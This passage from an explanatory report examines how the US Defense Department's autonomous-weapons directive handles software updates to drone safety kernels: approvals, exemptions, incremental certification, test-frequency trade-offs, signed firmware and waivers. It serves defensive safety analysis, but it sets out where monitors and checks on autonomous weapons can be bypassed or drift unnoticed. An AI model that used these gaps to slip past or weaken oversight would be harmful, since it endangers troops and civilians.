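The directive also requires proof that a weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, so it was evidently written with frequent updates in mind. But it requires only "appropriate" testing after a change and does not define "critical safety feature", so a developer could satisfy it with a long test or a short one.

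### Who approves, and which weapons escape

Autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval as well as testing. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the Vice Chairman must approve it again before it enters service.

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Each new version is compared with the approved version rather than the previous one, so fifty small updates could add up to a substantial difference. But the directive gives no measure of "substantially", and someone has to keep making the comparison. A working group advises on whether a weapon needs approval, but only when the responsible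 military service or agency asks. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision had made the review easier to follow without adding major new limits.

Several kinds of weapon need no senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or uncrewed vehicles against incoming objects or equipment
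- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

A drone that flies itself to a target its pilot has locked on to would normally count as semi-autonomous. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For such a weapon, the most important change may be a new instruction to its crew, which comparing software versions would not reveal.

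The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Neither the waiver clause nor the exemptions mention the duty to re-test changed software, so on paper that duty still applies in both cases.

### Why unchanged kernel code is not enough

A developer can easily show that an update didn't change the kernel's code, but this doesn't prove that the kernel is still safe. The 54 m stopping distance, for example, was also unchanged, but it was too short for a faster drone. To decide what to re-test, engineers use change-impact analysis, in which they trace everything each change could affect through data, timing and shared hardware. For Amazon's lidar update, they would have traced the effects from the sensor through the height estimate and the landing logic to the motors.

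For a drone's safety kernel, the analysis has to cover at least four things.

| What the kernel depends on | What an update could change | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Units, accuracy, or how old a reading is when it arrives | Compare the readings with independently measured values |
| Timing | The load on a shared processor or data bus | Measure the kernel's slowest reaction under the heaviest load |
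| Speed and weight limits | Top speed, or the payloads the drone accepts | Approach each limit at the highest speed and weight the new version allows |
| Commands crossing the interface | New messages, or a new route to the motors or warhead | List every command and check that the kernel still blocks the forbidden ones |

These tests should compare each release with a fixed limit rather than with the previous release. Suppose a test accepts each weekly release if its kernel reacts no more than 10 ms later than the previous week's. Over 26 weeks, the reaction time could grow from 0.2 s to 0.46 s without any release failing the test, and a drone flying at 20 m/s would overrun its 54 m margin by about 5 m.

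### Certifying only what changed

Contract-based incremental certification promises to limit re-testing to the part that changed. Each component gets a contract with two parts, the assumptions it makes about everything else and the guarantee it gives when those assumptions hold. Let A be the kernel's assumptions, G its guarantee and U what the guidance software promises. If the kernel relies only on the guidance software, the argument is

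if U ⇒ A, and A ⇒ G, then U ⇒ G

Engineers prove A ⇒ G once. After each guidance update, they only have to check that the new version still keeps its promise U.

For the boundary kernel, the guarantee G is that the drone stays inside the boundary. The assumptions A might be that the drone flies no faster than 20 m/s, that the kernel reacts within 0.2 s and that the drone can brake at 4 m/s². An update that raises the maximum speed to 30 m/s would then clearly violate the contract. Braking depends partly on payload, so the people who load the drone must also help keep the braking assumption true.

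The logic is sound and the method works well for weekly updates, but it fails when the contract omits an assumption. If the designers had recorded the 54 m figure without noting that it was valid only up to 20 m/s, the faster version would have passed every contract check.

Relying on a contract also fails when nobody can verify its assumptions. Testers can easily check a speed cap, but not an assumption that the perception software never reports a position more than 5 m wrong. If they run 1,000 varied simulations without seeing such an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That is far too high for a kernel meant to keep accidents rare. Giving the kernel its own position sensor would remove the assumption from the contract.

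An update can disturb the kernel even if every message across the interface is correct. A larger network, for instance, may heat the circuit board or drain the battery faster, which can affect a kernel that shares them. The enemy can also break an assumption when no software has changed, for example by starting to fake satellite signals. The directive covers this case in principle, because it requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing.

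### A 40-hour test and a 3-hour test

Assume a drone gets one guidance update a week. A full safety test takes 40 hours on a test stand and covers the kernel, the backup controller and long simulated missions. An interface test takes 3 hours and covers only the four items in the table above.

The full test would take 52 × 40 = 2,080 hours a year, and the interface test 52 × 3 = 156. With a 40-hour working week, the full test would occupy one test stand all year, and each release would finish testing just as the next one arrived.

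The shorter test saves 1,924 hours, but it would miss faults that take longer than 3 hours to appear, such as memory that slowly fills up, and faults in places that the change-impact analysis wrongly ruled out. It might not reveal that a newly trained controller relies on the monitor ten times as often as the old one, because measuring that rate takes many missions. It also would not test whether the backup controller can recover from manoeuvres that the old software never flew.

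A developer could run the full test on every nth release and the interface test on the others. If the full test always finds the fault, and the fault stays in the software until then, a fault that the interface test misses is in service for an average of

(n − 1) / 2 weeks

| Full test | Hours a year | Average time a missed fault is in service |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | 2,080 | None |
| Every 4th release | 637 | 1.5 weeks |
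| Every 13th release | 304 | 6 weeks |
| Once a year | 193 | 25.5 weeks |
| Never | 156 | Until something else reveals it |

On these assumptions, a full test every fourth release looks like a good compromise. It takes less than a third of the hours needed to test every release, and no missed fault stays in service for more than three weeks. Three weeks might be too long for a fault that lets a warhead arm beside its crew, so any release that affects the arming controller's inputs should get the full test immediately.

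The figures exclude the change-impact analysis. If that takes 5 hours per release, it adds 260 hours a year, more than the interface tests. Ten test stands could finish a fully automated 40-hour test in about 4 hours, as long as its parts can run separately, so a military that can afford the extra stands has much less reason to choose the short test. Flight tests are harder to speed up because they need airspace, crews and suitable weather.

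### Ownership, signatures and waivers

A test doesn't protect anyone if the team that fails it can change the limit. One safeguard is to give control of the kernel to a separate team or authority whose success doesn't depend on how many targets the drone hits. Munition review boards already have a similar role for arming devices. For the rest of the weapon, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for testing changes, but the military services carry out the tests, and the directive doesn't make anyone the owner of a kernel. On the Air Force's drone wingmen, each aircraft's maker controls its flight software, but both makers also compete to sell mission software.

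Signed firmware can enforce the division between teams. The device accepts a new program only if it has a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The guidance team would have a key for its own computer but none for the kernel. This division fails if the same manager controls both keys, and a signature proves only who approved a program, not that anyone tested it. The ban on reprogramming arming logic is stricter because it leaves nobody with a key.

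Public descriptions of the Air Force's wingmen and of Ukraine's guidance modules don't mention separate keys. The White House memorandum gives a reason to use them, because it requires that no company be able to materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also forbids arrangements that let a company disable such a system. A supplier with sole control of a kernel's key might be able to do that, so the government would probably have to hold the key or share control of it.

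Commanders will sometimes have good reason to waive a limit, and a written record makes the decision visible. The record should include who waived which limit, on which drones, why and until when. The kernel's owner needs to know if units waive the same limit every week, because the limit may be badly chosen or the units may have stopped taking it seriously.

This measure has the strongest evidence of use. Pentagon acquisition rules must require a written explanation whenever a weapon is exempt from senior review. Congress has also enacted a section titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. But the directive's waiver concerns the senior review, so a crew that switched off a boundary monitor for one mission would not need one.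 Outsiders also have little chance to check how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

### Pressure to shorten reviews

The White House memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also demands rigorous testing. A week after its release, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty update of the directive could weaken reviews and lead to friendly fire. Gallego asked how the department would protect its own troops if the revision shortened testing. He had received no reply by the following week, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

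Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 edition, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the military would prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. That is plausible for faults that make a drone miss, because crews notice them at once. His prediction is less reassuring for a safety kernel, because a fault there may stay hidden until the kernel is needed.

Software is also likely to change more often. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. If drones got a new version every night, as Hegseth envisages in his 2025 memo on retraining models, even running the 3-hour test on each one would take 1,095 hours a year, and the 40-hour test 14,600.

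The reporting rules for weapons that shoot down or disable drones show how paperwork can favour speed. In October, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A memo dated 5 November required officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Delay carries a risk because a base without defences may be attacked, but Vincent mentions no matching record of the risks officials accept when they approve a request. If the same practice spread to attack drones, a reviewer who asked for the 40-hour test would have to explain the delay, but might not have to explain accepting the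 3-hour test instead.

Some members of Congress want to make the rules harder to relax. A bill approved by a Senate panel in 2026 would write the directive's review into law and require fail-safe mechanisms, a way to end an attack, and records of how a weapon selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS adds that the military would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. Those reports could show that an update had made a kernel ineffective, but only after the kernel had failed in use.
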